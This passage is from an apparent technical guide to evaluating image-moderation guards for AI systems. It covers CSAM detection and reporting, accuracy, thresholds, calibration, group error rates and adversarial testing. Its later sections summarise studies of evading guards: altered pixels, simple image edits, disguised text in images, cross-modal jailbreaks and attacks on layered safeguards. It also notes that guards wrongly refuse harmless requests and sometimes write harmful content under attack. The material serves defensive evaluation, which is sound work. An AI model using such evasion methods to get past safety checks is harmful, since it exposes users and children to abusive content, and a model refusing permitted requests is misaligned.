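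| Found by hash matching | 855 | 380 |
| Left for the classifier | 145 | 620 |
| Missed if the classifier catches 84.5% | 22 | 96 |
| Missed if it catches 61.3% | 56 | 240 |

The number of missed images more than quadrupled between the two columns, although neither tool became less accurate. The gap between the last two rows also grew, from 34 images to 144. A classifier's weaknesses affect more children as new material becomes more common.

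OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) explains that testing AI models with CSAM, even simulated CSAM, is illegal in the United States. Developers of an image generator therefore cannot test it for this harm the way they test it for violence. OpenAI has supported a bill in New York to protect responsible detection and reporting work.

### From upload to report

A service that accepts or generates images can arrange the work as follows:

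1. **Match.** The software computes the image's hashes and compares them with the lists. If one matches, it blocks the image, restricts access to it and places it in the review queue. The image does not go to the classifier, the general guard or the guarded model.
2. **Score.** If nothing matches, the CSAM classifier scores the image. The software holds an image that scores above the threshold and adds it to the same queue, with the most urgent cases first. Only images below the threshold continue to the general guard.
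3. **Review.** A trained person decides whether the image appears to be CSAM. The review tool should limit exposure, for example by blurring the image until the reviewer needs to see it, and should record the decision.
4. **Report.** The operator sends confirmed cases to NCMEC or the national hotline, with information that helps investigators identify a suspect and the right jurisdiction, such as IP addresses and device identifiers. It keeps the records that the law requires and acts on the account.

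Hash matches need review, just as scores do, because a match can be false and a hash list can contain mistakes. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* warns that a false accusation can be devastating, since many people depend on one account for their email, photographs and other services. The operator should let users appeal and should avoid permanently closing an account based on a score alone.

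A small company can get most of these parts for free. PDQ is open to anyone, and eligible companies can license PhotoDNA through the Tech Coalition, an industry group. OpenAI's classifier is free, but applicants must show that they can review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. ROOST's review tool, Coop, supports both review and reporting, and connects to hash matching and Google's classifier. ROOST expects better tools to lead to more reports even if abuse does not increase, because thousands of registered companies currently report little or nothing.

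When a ChatGPT user tries to find abusive material, OpenAI now displays a warning with information about specialist help, removes the conversation and pauses the account for 24 hours. After repeated attempts, it may close the account and report the user to the authorities. For anyone who uploads CSAM, OpenAI's stated policy is an immediate ban and a report to NCMEC.

### Legal duties in the United States, Britain and the European Union

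The law in many places distinguishes between reporting CSAM and searching for it. As of 2025, US federal law required a provider that learned of apparent CSAM on its service to report it to NCMEC and preserve the reported material for a year, but did not require the provider to search for it. Once a reviewer confirms an image flagged by an operator's classifier, however, the operator knows about the image and must report it.

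Since March 2025, Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 has required services where users share content to assess the risk of illegal material and take proportionate steps against it. Codes of practice from the regulator, Ofcom, recommend hash matching for file-sharing services with a high risk of CSAM and for certain larger services. A company may use other measures if it can show they meet the duty.

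In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires hosting services to inform the authorities when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, but it imposes no general duty to monitor users. EU privacy law restricts the scanning of private messages. A temporary exemption allowed messaging services to scan them voluntarily for CSAM, and the last extension agreed by 2025 ran until April 3, 2026. On April 2, 2026, François and colleagues reported that a number of child safety programmes in the EU had already stopped. An operator with European users should get legal advice on the current rules before scanning private messages, even if it already scans public uploads.

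## Measuring accuracy and setting thresholds

On images held out from their own dataset, Helff and colleagues measured a recall of 91% and a precision of 88% for LlavaGuard 7B. Llama Guard 3 Vision had a recall of 0.56% on the same test. But on Google's test of violent images, under Google's policy, LlavaGuard had a recall of 100% and a precision of only 39.8%, while ShieldGemma 2 had a recall of 90.4% and a precision of 80.3%. Each time, the better guard came from the people who built the test. A buyer has to work out how much of the lead comes from the test's policy, task and choice of images, and how much from a better classifier.

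### Why guards win on their own tests

Google ran LlavaGuard on its test images twice, once with LlavaGuard's own policy and prompt format and once with Google's. The table gives the share of harmless images that each guard flagged, calculated from the precision, recall and share of harmful images in *ShieldGemma 2*:

| Test images | LlavaGuard, own policy | LlavaGuard, Google's policy | ShieldGemma 2 |
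|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 66% | 31% | 8% |
| Dangerous content | About 100% | 39% | 9% |
| Violence | 81% | 71% | 10% |

LlavaGuard flagged nearly every image in the dangerous-content test when it used its own policy. Its F1 was still 80.3, because 67% of those images were harmful. Changing the policy and format removed more than half of its false alarms on sexual and dangerous content, so much of its poor result there came from a difference in what the policies forbid. The change made little difference on violence. Either LlavaGuard classifies violent images poorly, or it doesn't follow a policy written in an unfamiliar format.

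The comparison also depends on thresholds. Google chose the best thresholds for ShieldGemma 2 and for Gemma 3, the general-purpose model ShieldGemma 2 was built from, but used LlavaGuard's verdicts without adjusting a threshold. A stricter threshold might have given LlavaGuard fewer false alarms with little loss of recall. Google's average score of 89.1% probably does not settle this. Google describes it as an area under the precision-recall curve, which would cover all thresholds, but it also equals the average of the three F1 scores in the results table, which depend on the threshold. Gemma 3 was not fine-tuned as an image guard and flagged about 11% of the harmless violence images, which suggests that Google's fine-tuning explains little of the gap on false alarms.

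Llama Guard 3 Vision's result mostly reflects the task it was tested on. Meta built the model for conversations, and it caught 91.6% of harmful answers in the company's own conversation test. Even on conversations, a different test can reverse a finding. Chi and colleagues found answers much easier to judge than requests, but *SingGuard* reports that on a collection called MMDS, weaker models such as Llama Guard 3 Vision score 15 to 30 F1 points lower on answers than on requests.

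The sources of the images also differ. Google generated all of its internal test images, while LlavaGuard's dataset came from an existing photo collection and web searches. Helff and colleagues write that LlavaGuard would benefit from more synthetic images in its training and test data.

### UnsafeBench and what happened when Google relabelled it

A third-party test avoids some of these problems. UnsafeBench, by Qu and colleagues, has 10,146 labelled images, about half from the web and half from a gallery of AI-generated pictures. Its 11 categories come from an early OpenAI policy for image generation: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content, illegal activity, deception, politics, health and spam. Many services allow political pictures, so a guard with a narrower policy will appear to miss many unsafe images.

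Whether real or generated images were harder to classify depended on the classifier. Stable Diffusion's built-in filter had an F1 of 0.833 on real sexual images and 0.727 on generated ones, while the MultiHeaded detector scored higher on the generated ones. Most of the generated images came from Stable Diffusion, so a good score on them is weak evidence that a classifier will work well on images from current generators.

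Qu and colleagues also trained three classifiers on 80% of UnsafeBench and tested them on the remaining 20% and on five outside datasets. The outside averages below are unweighted averages of the five published scores, and differ slightly from the paper's own averages in three of the four rows.

| Classifier | F1 on UnsafeBench | Average F1 on outside sets |
|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier on CLIP's image features | 0.859 | 0.70 |
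| Fine-tuned vision-language model (LLaVA) | 0.844 | 0.81 |
| CLIP with learned prompts | 0.687 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4V, no training on UnsafeBench | 0.717 | 0.79 |

The classifier that ranked first on its own test set ranked last elsewhere, so an operator who had seen only the first column would have bought the wrong one. Prompt wording also affected the scores. GPT-4V scored 0.61 when asked only whether an image was safe, and 0.68 and 0.71 with prompts that defined the categories.

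Google used UnsafeBench as an outside test for ShieldGemma 2, but kept only the images labelled sexual, violent or self-harm and relabelled them under its own three policies. That left 603 images. So few were harmful under the violence and dangerous content policies that, for those two policies, Google reported only the share of harmless images each guard passed. A guard that never flagged anything would score 100% on this measure. For violence, ShieldGemma 2 passed 95.9% of harmless images and LlavaGuard, given Google's policy, passed 40.1%.

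For dangerous content, ShieldGemma 2 passed 88.7% of harmless images, fewer than GPT-4o mini (92.3%) or Gemma 3 (93.8%). It caught all of the harmful images, while the other two models each caught 80%, but the test had so few harmful images that 80% could mean four out of five. Relabelling UnsafeBench was reasonable, since a guard should be judged by the policy it is given, but it means two papers can both report a score on UnsafeBench after labelling the same image differently.

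### The 2026 guards on one another's tests

The SafeAtlas-VL paper by Wang and colleagues has one of the broadest comparisons so far. These are some of its F1 scores:

| Guard | LlavaGuard's test, images | VLGuard, requests | BeaverTails-V, answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard 7B | 75.6 | 36.7 | 48.4 |
| GuardReasoner-VL 7B | 67.1 | 89.8 | 52.5 |
| ProGuard 7B | 70.2 | 77.8 | 77.6 |
| NVIDIA Nemotron 3.5 | 43.0 | 88.2 | 74.0 |
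| Llama Guard 4 | 18.3 | 63.9 | 51.8 |
| SafeAtlas Guard 8B | 71.7 | 94.1 | 79.1 |

LlavaGuard scores highest on its own test but does poorly on conversations, which its makers did not design it for. SafeAtlas Guard is more consistent, and Wang and colleagues trained it without these benchmarks' training sets. It still had two advantages over the other guards. Wang and colleagues used validation data from BeaverTails-V to define its five risk levels. They also set its threshold separately for each benchmark, using that benchmark's validation data where it existed, while the other guards kept their ordinary decision rules.

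*Shieldstral* reports an average F1 of 83.8 on VLGuard, UnsafeBench and LlavaGuard's test, against 77.6 for OmniGuard, the next best. Mistral used a fixed threshold of 0.5 and kept all test samples out of its training data. Excluding only the test samples is a weaker safeguard than excluding their whole source, because training images from the same collection can share subjects and labelling habits with the test images. LlavaGuard again had the highest score on its own test, with 81.4.

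LlavaGuard's F1 on that test is 75.6 in one paper and 81.4 in another, and works out to 89.6 from the recall and precision its makers reported. Some of this variation may come from images that Mistral could not obtain, and the rest from different model versions or prompts. A five-point difference between guards in separate papers is much smaller than this variation, so it is not a good reason to buy one over the other.

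An average can also hide large differences between tests. In *SingGuard*'s comparison, Gemini 3 Pro averaged 0.77 over eight tests, but its scores ranged from 0.55 on MMDS answers to 0.97 on JailBreakV, a set of manipulated requests. *SingGuard* warns that guards trained on the same attack templates score near the maximum on tests of this kind. Wang and colleagues found a similar problem with video in the Omni-UBench study. GuardReasoner-Omni 7B had an F1 of 0.97 on one video collection but caught only 8% of harmful clips in another that it had not seen in training.

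Omni-UBench's overall score is the geometric mean of three scores, which measure how well a guard catches harm, passes ordinary content and ignores irrelevant cues. This penalises a guard that is very bad at any one of the three. Qwen2.5-Omni 3B scored 80.3 for catching harm but 32.3 overall, because it flagged most harmless inputs. MiMo-V2.5, a general-purpose model not trained as a guard, had the best overall score, 91.9.

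### What happens when harm is rare

Public tests contain far more harmful material than most services receive. Meta's results for Llama Guard 3 Vision don't state the share, but it follows from the published rates. If h is the share of harmful items:

precision = recall × h / [recall × h + false positive rate × (1 − h)]

On requests, the guard had a precision of 0.891, a recall of 0.623 and a false positive rate of 0.052. These three figures are consistent only if about 40% of the test requests were harmful. For answers, the harmful share works out to about 30%.

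Suppose the same guard checks a million answers a day, with its published recall of 0.916 and false positive rate of 0.016:

| Harmful share | Harmful answers caught | Harmless answers flagged | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (Meta's test) | 274,800 | 11,200 | 96% | 0.94 |
| 1% | 9,160 | 15,840 | 37% | 0.52 |
| 0.1% | 916 | 15,984 | 5% | 0.10 |

The guard has the same recall and false positive rate in all three rows, but when 0.1% of answers are harmful, about 19 of every 20 answers it blocks are harmless. Raising precision to 50% at that share without losing recall would require a false positive rate of about 0.09%, roughly a seventeenth of the published figure.

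A vendor's precision and F1 depend on the share of harmful content in its test set, so they are a poor guide to performance on a service with a different share. Recall and the false positive rate don't change with the share, so a buyer should ask for those two numbers and use them to recalculate precision and F1 for their own service. Recall and the false positive rate do change if the content itself differs, for example if the harmful items on the service are subtler than those in the test.

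### Calibration

A guard is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of items with a score of 0.70 are harmful. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts verdicts into groups by the guard's confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = sum over groups of (share of items in the group) × |accuracy − confidence|

If a guard gives 800 verdicts with 95% confidence and 90% of them are correct, and another 200 with 70% confidence and 60% of those are correct, its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06.

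Many guards are too confident in their verdicts. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024), which covers text guards, found this in the first three generations of Llama Guard and in WildGuard, but not in the Aegis guards. It also tested several corrections that need no retraining. Temperature scaling, which adjusts the T in ShieldGemma 2's score formula, helped more when guards judged answers. Contextual calibration, which corrects for a guard's lean towards one verdict on an input with no content, helped more when they judged requests. On a set of adversarial requests, contextual calibration reduced the first Llama Guard's error from 69.3% to 58.7% but raised one Aegis guard's from 40.4% to 54.5%, so an operator should check any correction on labelled data before using it.

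A score that is calibrated on a test set will also be wrong on live traffic if the harmful share differs. The odds of harm have to be multiplied by a correction:

odds in traffic = odds in test × [h / (1 − h) in traffic] / [h / (1 − h) in test]

Suppose 40% of the test items are harmful and 1% of the traffic is. On the test set, a score of 0.70 means the odds that an item is harmful are 0.70 / 0.30 = 2.33. The overall odds of harm are 0.667 in the test set and 0.0101 in traffic, so the same score in traffic means odds of 2.33 × 0.0101 / 0.667 = 0.035, or a probability of about 3.4%.

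Small differences in score are an unreliable guide to which of two items is riskier. In the SafeAtlas-VL study, people comparing two items judged the higher-scoring one riskier in 34% of pairs whose scores differed by less than 5 points out of 100, and in 97% of pairs whose scores differed by 50 or more.

### Choosing a threshold from the costs of the two errors

With a calibrated probability p, flagging an item is worthwhile when the expected cost of missing it exceeds the expected cost of wrongly flagging it:

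p > cost of a false flag / (cost of a false flag + cost of a miss)

If a miss is 10 times as bad as a false flag, the operator should flag everything with a probability above 1/11, or about 9%. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the threshold is about 1%. These are probabilities in live traffic. Under the shares in the last example, they correspond to test-set scores of about 0.87 and 0.40.

An operator who doesn't trust the calibration can count errors instead. The example below uses a hypothetical guard that checks a million images, 1% of which are harmful. Errors are weighted so that one false flag counts as 1.

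| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Cost if a miss = 10 | Cost if a miss = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 96% | 5.0% | 400 | 49,500 | 53,500 | **89,500** |
| 0.5 | 90% | 2.0% | 1,000 | 19,800 | 29,800 | 119,800 |
| 0.8 | 78% | 0.5% | 2,200 | 4,950 | **26,950** | 224,950 |

The customary threshold of 0.5 is not the best choice in either case. Nobody can say exactly how much worse a missed threat is than a false alarm, but a rough ratio is enough to rule out some thresholds. The ratio will differ between categories, because a missed suicide threat may lead to a death, whereas a missed picture of a weapon on a hunting forum does little harm.

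A service can use the same arithmetic to choose between guards. On the hateful images in UnsafeBench, the small classifier Q16 had an F1 of 0.533 and GPT-4V had 0.423. But Q16 missed 30.6% of the hateful images, while GPT-4V missed only 14.4%. GPT-4V also flagged 42.5% of the harmless images, compared with 16.6% for Q16. If 1% of a service's images are hateful, GPT-4V is the better choice only when a miss is more than about 160 times as bad as a false flag.

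The choice of threshold also depends on how many items human reviewers can check. If they can check 5,000 images a day, a threshold that sends them 25,000 is unworkable, however much worse a miss is than a false alarm. The operator can instead automatically block items that score above a high threshold and send reviewers as many of the items just below it as they have time to check.

### When the labels themselves are in doubt

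All these figures depend on the labels being correct, but the people who labelled UnsafeBench agreed only moderately with each other. They also left out images they could not classify, which makes the test easier than classifying real traffic.

Labelling errors distort accuracy measurements most when harm is rare. Suppose a sample of 10,000 images contains 100 harmful ones, and labellers wrongly mark 2% of the harmless images as harmful. The sample would then have 298 images labelled harmful, 198 of them wrongly. A perfect guard would flag only the 100 harmful images, so its measured recall would be 34%. Having a second person check every item labelled harmful removes most of this error and takes a few hundred extra judgments.

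Guards are least accurate on content that people also disagree about. In Omni-UBench, four of the best models averaged about 90% accuracy on plainly harmful categories such as illegal activity and fraud, 73% on unlicensed professional advice, and 55% on other sensitive topics such as ethics and politics. Some of the answers scored as errors are probably defensible readings of an unclear rule. An operator can report disputed items separately. If most of the guard's mistakes are among them, the operator should rewrite the rule before replacing the guard.

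### Error rates for different groups of people

A low overall false positive rate can hide a high one for some of the people in the pictures. Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, ran three older nudity and pornography classifiers on two collections of photographs with people in them, treating every image as harmless. The table shows the share of images wrongly flagged:

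| Classifier | Women, web photographs | Men, web photographs | Women, MSCOCO | Men, MSCOCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier trained on CLIP features | 18.5% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| Stable Diffusion's safety checker | 5.5% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Older image network | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |

Many of the flagged women were eating, playing sport or posing for a camera. The researchers mapped which parts of a picture affected the verdict. For the classifier with the largest gap, these were mainly women's faces, in one case even though a man with much more bare skin stood beside the woman. That classifier's false positive rate on a control set without people was 0.009%.

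All three classifiers also flagged people with lighter skin more often than people with darker skin. That evidence is weaker, because the collections had about eight times as many images of lighter-skinned people. The web photographs may also have included more suggestive pictures of women than of men, which would explain part of the largest gap but not the maps of faces. Leu and colleagues could not measure missed harm, because they did not test harmful images. They lacked a reliable collection and had ethical concerns about downloading and keeping one. The gap in OpenAI's CSAM classifier was in missed harm.

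These classifiers are much simpler than the guards of 2026, and their gaps may not have carried over. But the headline results for ShieldGemma 2 and Shieldstral are broken down only by policy and test set, so a buyer can't use them to compare groups. An operator can measure the false positive rate for each group using only harmless photographs with suitable labels.

### A test plan

1. Write down the policy, the cost ratio for each category and the lowest acceptable recall before looking at any results. Otherwise it is tempting to choose the measure on which the preferred guard does best.

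2. Before launch, when there is no traffic yet, combine harmful test items with plenty of ordinary ones. *PGuard* (2026), which presents a guard for mixed-media models, offers a useful pattern. It adds everyday picture questions and captions from general collections to the usual safety benchmarks, and tests over-refusal separately with harmless text requests.

3. After launch, draw samples from the service's own traffic and label them under its own policy, without showing labellers the guard's verdict. A purely random sample is wasteful: at a harmful share of 0.1%, finding 100 harmful images would take about 100,000 labels. It is better to sample flagged and unflagged items separately. Suppose a guard flags 20,000 of a million images. Reviewers label 1,000 of those and find 400 harmful, which suggests 8,000 in all. They label 5,000 of the 980,000 unflagged images and find 5 harmful, which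 suggests 980 missed. Estimated recall is 8,000 / 8,980 = 89%.

4. Put a confidence interval on every rate. For a simple proportion p measured on n items, the 95% interval is roughly p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). The precision of 40% in the last step has a margin of about 3 points. The recall is much less certain because it depends on only five missed images, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 96%. The formula fails when the count is zero. Leu and colleagues' CLIP-based classifier flagged none of 223 photographs of older people, which is still compatible with a true rate of about 1.3%.

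5. Break the results down by harm category, language, real or generated image, presence of text in the image, and the apparent sex, age and skin tone of the people shown. Each slice needs its own interval. With 20 slices, one will probably look alarming by chance, so repeat the test on new images before acting on it.

6. Choose the threshold on one half of the labelled data and report results on the other half. Run competing guards on the same items and count only the cases where they differ. If guard A alone is right on 30 items and guard B alone on 18, the lead of 12 has a margin of about 14, and the test has not separated them.

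7. Test again whenever the guard, its policy or the guarded model changes, and at regular intervals even if nothing has. Keep one fixed set of items and draw one fresh sample each time. If the score drops on the fixed set, something in the system has changed. If it drops only on the fresh sample, users are sending different material, and the operator needs new labels before it can choose a new threshold.

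## Testing the guard against altered and adversarial images

Accuracy tests usually use images as people posted them, but someone trying to get past a guard can alter the image first. An adversarial image is one altered on purpose so that a model misclassifies it, and the change may be too small for a person to notice. A guard that catches nine in ten ordinary harmful images may catch far fewer altered ones, so the operator needs to test those separately. The result depends heavily on how much access to the guard the test gives the attacker.

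### What the attacker can do

| Attacker's access | What it allows | Guards exposed to it |
|---|---|---|
| Full access to the guard's weights | Calculating which small changes to an image make "safe" more probable | Any guard that people can download, such as Llama Guard 4 or ShieldGemma 2 |
| Queries only | Submitting images and seeing which ones pass | Commercial services and guards inside a product |
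| Ordinary image edits | Changing a picture with common software, without studying the guard | All guards |

People who mean no harm also alter pictures when they take screenshots, apply filters or turn photographs black and white. A guard that fails on these changes will miss harmful images even on a service that nobody is attacking.

Most tests measure how often harmful content passes as safe. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) shows that attackers can also make guards flag harmless images. Chi and colleagues write that making a guard flag a safe conversation does not seem to be a useful goal, but such attacks matter on any service where a flag can suspend an account or where false flags could fill the reviewers' queue.

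### Meta's test of Llama Guard 3 Vision

In 2024, Chi and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 Vision against an attacker with full access. They took 100 harmful conversations that included an image and altered each image to make the guard more likely to answer "safe". The table shows how many harmful items the guard missed:

| Image | Requests missed | Answers missed |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 21% | 6% |
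| Small changes | 70% | 22% |
| Changes of any size | 82% | 27% |

After small changes, the guard missed 62% of the requests it had originally caught, but only 17% of the answers it had caught. With 100 conversations, the rates of 70% and 22% each have a margin of error of 8 or 9 points, so the gap between them is too large to be due to chance.

The request check depends heavily on the image. If a user asks "How do I use this?" with a photograph of a weapon, a guard that misreads the photograph has no other evidence of harm. The answer check also receives the guarded model's answer, which normally describes the harmful thing in words, and changing the pixels does not change those words.

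A second test, on 100 conversations without images, supports this explanation. When the researchers altered the user's text, missed requests rose from 4% to 72%, but missed answers rose only from 16% to 30%. When they put the misleading text into the answer, missed answers rose to 75%. Anyone who controls the answer can therefore easily fool the answer check, which works mainly because attackers usually don't have that control. A product that repeats long passages of the user's text, such as a translator or proofreader, may get less protection from the check and needs its own test.

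Chi and colleagues call their results a reasonable upper bound because they could see the harmful answer when they altered the images. A real attacker would not see an answer that the guard had blocked, although someone with a copy of the guarded model could produce similar answers.

### Simple edits against three commercial services

An operator who buys moderation as a service is more likely to face people who edit a picture and try again. In *Old Tricks, New Models*, Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026) audited OpenAI's moderation service, Amazon Rekognition and Google Cloud SafeSearch in July 2026. They sent about 600,000 queries and used seven simple edits that require no knowledge of the service.

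For each service, they first submitted the original images and kept only those it flagged. They then submitted edited copies and counted how many passed. Four of the seven edits had adjustable strength, and for these the researchers used the strongest version that kept the picture above a set level of similarity to the original. Without that limit, between 86% and 100% of the pornographic images that OpenAI's service had flagged eventually passed, depending on the edit, but some of those pictures may have been too damaged for anyone to recognise.

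All three services received the same 1,000 pornographic images:

| | Amazon | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals flagged | 96.2% | 98.5% | 91.2% |
| Flagged images that passed after a fixed edit, lowest to highest | 1.8–44.0% | 0.8–6.3% | 1.3–8.1% |
| Flagged images that passed after one adjustable edit, at a moderate similarity limit | 45.5% | 31.7% | 30.4% |
| All images flagged both before and after the most effective fixed edit | 54% | 92% | 84% |

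The last row follows from the published figures. Amazon flagged more of the original images than OpenAI but far fewer after that edit, so the edit reversed their ranking. The ranking also depends on how the researchers decided whether a service had flagged an image. They counted an image as unsafe if Amazon returned any moderation label, but for Google they required a rating of "likely" or "very likely". An operator who set different thresholds would get different rates.

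The rates also varied by content. The most effective fixed edit changed 8.1% of OpenAI's flags on the pornographic images, 21.5% on the Hateful Memes collection and 34.7% on the sexual, violent and self-harm categories of UnsafeBench. Within UnsafeBench, self-harm images were the easiest to get past the service, and violent images were generally the hardest.

All these figures measure changed decisions rather than accuracy. If a service wrongly flagged a harmless image and then passed the edited copy, the audit counted a successful attack, although the second verdict was correct. The rates exclude harmful images that passed unedited. On UnsafeBench, OpenAI's service flagged only 704 of 3,010 originals, so the 34.7% represents about 244 images. The service doesn't apply its hate category to images, so the 1,337 memes it flagged must have triggered another category, and the 21.5% is weak evidence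 about hateful memes.

Images that score just above the threshold are probably the easiest to flip, which may explain part of the difference between categories. An operator can check this by comparing the original scores of images whose classification changed with the scores of those whose classification stayed the same.

Alecci and colleagues did not test guards that operators run themselves, such as LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma 2. The evidence supports their conclusion that a commercial moderation service should be one layer among several. An attacker who can try several edits on the same picture will succeed at least as often as one who uses only the single most effective edit.

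### Llama Guard 4 with the guarded model under attack

How much harm reaches the user also depends on the guarded model. *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* reports the combined result for Llama Guard 4 placed in front of LLaVA-1.5, an older vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. The attacks in the last two columns are cross-modal, meaning that they spread the harmful request across image and text. The table shows the share of inputs that led to a harmful answer:

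| Test set | Plain requests, no guard | Plain requests, guard | Three attacks, no guard | Three attacks, guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench | 38% | 6% | 87–96% | 9–20% |
| VLSafe | 40% | 6% | 89–95% | 10–19% |
| VLSU, unsafe part | 37% | 6% | 84–94% | 18–28% |

Llama Guard 4 blocked most of the harmful answers in every row. It did worst on VLSU, the set built around compositional harm, where 19% to 30% of the answers that would have been harmful without the guard still got through. These results probably overstate how well the guard resists attack, because the attacks were aimed at the guarded model, and someone who also had the guard's weights could target both.

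The guard also lowered accuracy on harmless requests that look sensitive from 82.1% to 74.8%, mainly because of wrongful refusals. Accuracy on ordinary questions about pictures fell by about one point or less. The check took 2.3 seconds per input, about eight times as long as in Song and colleagues' policy test, so operators should time it on their own hardware.

### When two checks fail together

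An operator who checks both requests and answers needs to know how often both checks miss. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for two checks with miss rates p₁ and p₂ on the same inputs:

both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between the two checks' mistakes. With Meta's miss rates of 70% for the request check and 22% for the answer check, both checks miss 15% of harmful conversations if their errors are independent. If the request check misses every harmful conversation that the answer check misses, both miss 22%. In that case ρ is about 0.35, the highest value these two rates allow.

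Neither figure estimates Llama Guard 3 Vision's joint miss rate, because Meta altered the images separately for each check, whereas in a real conversation one image has to get past both. An image built to fool the request check might not affect the answer check. The answer check would then miss about 6%, its rate on unaltered images, and the joint rate could be no higher. An attacker could also build one image to fool both checks, but Meta did not measure this case.

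An image that misleads the guard may also mislead the model it protects, especially if one was built from the other. Meta fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 Vision from Llama 3.2-Vision, so this concern applies to an assistant that also runs on Llama 3.2-Vision. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) tested more than 40 models and found that adversarial images almost never worked on a model they were not made for. The exceptions give the concern some support. They were saved versions from different points in one model's training, and models with the same starting point and slightly different training data. A guard fine-tuned from the guarded model resembles these exceptions, although fine-tuning it as a classifier may change it more.

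Some direct measurements of joint failure exist, though not for images built to fool both models. Zhang and colleagues put WildGuard, a text guard, in front of two vision-language models and sent 100 harmful requests disguised in two ways. Multiplying the guard's miss rate by the model's harmful-answer rate without a guard gives the result expected if their errors were independent:

| Model and disguise | Guard missed | Harmful answers, no guard | Expected with guard | Measured with guard |
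|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3, disguise A | 72% | 57% | 41% | 48% |
| InternVL3, disguise B | 70% | 39% | 27% | 25% |
| Pixtral, disguise A | 72% | 60% | 43% | 44% |
| Pixtral, disguise B | 70% | 51% | 36% | 31% |

The differences go in both directions and are within the margin of about 10 points for samples of this size. The two layers of OpenAI's Images 2.0 system were also close to independent. In both cases, nobody adjusted the test requests after seeing which ones the guard caught.

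Other pairs of checks are far from independent. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested text checks on the actions of AI agents. Two language models each missed 10.5% of harmful actions, and together they missed 5.2%, well above the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. A set of fixed rules and a language model together missed 1.3%, close to the expected 1.4%. Adding a different kind of check may therefore help more than adding a second model.

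Prediction is even harder when the attacker adapts. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked a stack of seven text safeguards and compared the result with an estimate based on measuring each safeguard alone. The estimate was too optimistic in every case where the data were good enough to tell. The estimated refusal rate for a set of harmless requests was also too low, at 60%, when the full stack refused 83%. The guard classifier reduced one attack's success rate from 74% to 3%, but a different attack that used about a thirtieth of the search effort succeeded 19% of the time. An operator should therefore test the assembled system with more than one kind of attack.

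### Designing the test

To test the guard against ordinary edits, an operator can take 200 harmful and 200 harmless images from its own service and alter them as its users do, such as by taking screenshots, recompressing them or applying common filters. People should check that the harm is still recognisable in each edited copy of a harmful image. Otherwise, the test may count it as an error when the guard passes a picture that no longer shows anything harmful.

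The operator should count verdicts that change in either direction, from caught to missed and from missed to caught. *On the Robustness of Vision-Language Models in Zero-shot Privacy Classification* (2025) points out that opposite changes can leave a score the same and hide poor robustness. If a guard catches 160 of 200 harmful images before an edit and 158 afterwards, it may have changed only two verdicts, or it may have missed 30 images it caught before and caught 28 it had missed.

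In a test, the guard must receive exactly what it would receive in use. When Zhang and colleagues gave WildGuard the disguised requests, it blocked 28% to 30% of them. When they gave it the plain requests behind the disguises, which no deployed guard would have, it blocked 98%, and the share of harmful answers fell to about 1%. They found that the code of several public test systems makes it easy to give the guard the plain requests by mistake. A buyer should ask a vendor which version of the request the guard received.

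Results for disguised text in images should be reported separately. In Omni-UBench, Wang and colleagues found that 15 guards and general-purpose models caught an average of 78% of harmful requests written plainly in an image, but only 43% when the text was also scrambled or encoded. On the scrambled set, OmniGuard 7B caught 9%, GuardReasoner-Omni 7B 67% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 93%. MultiGuard caught 100%, but it also flags most blank images, so its score is little evidence that it detects disguised text.

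For the full system, the operator should record the verdict on the request, the model's answer and the verdict on the answer for every test item. Here is an invented result for 200 altered harmful requests:

| Stage | Requests remaining |
|---|---|
| Sent | 200 |
| Passed the request check | 90 |
| Received a harmful answer | 40 |
| Passed the answer check | 10 |

The user receives a harmful answer in 10 of the 200 cases, or 5%. Suppose separate tests had found that the request check misses 45%, the model answers 30% harmfully without a guard, and the answer check misses 15%. Multiplying these rates would predict only about 4 harmful answers. The records also show where the system fails. If most of the 10 cases involve the same kind of image, adding another guard with the same weakness will not help much.

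Specialists working in a closed environment should run the attacks that use the guard's weights, and they should know about every defence in the system. *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* includes such a test of its detector, FlowGuard. On standard attacks, the detector had a 94% chance of ranking a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless request. When the attacker had full access and tried to make the attacks look normal to the detector, this fell to as low as 78% before the attacks stopped working. A buyer should ask for the figure measured against an attacker with full access.

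The test should also cover malformed output. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* found that, under some attacks, two text guards wrote harmful content instead of blocking it. The surrounding software should therefore never show the guard's output to the user.

### Defences and their costs

**Checking answers as well as requests** has the best direct evidence. Meta's figures show that the answer check withstands altered images better than the request check does. Its main drawback is that users wait longer to see the answer. For applications where a failure would be dangerous, Chi and colleagues also suggest limiting who can submit images or adding a text-only guard. If a text guard reads only the answer, altered pixels can affect it only by changing what the model writes, but the guard also lacks the context the picture provides.

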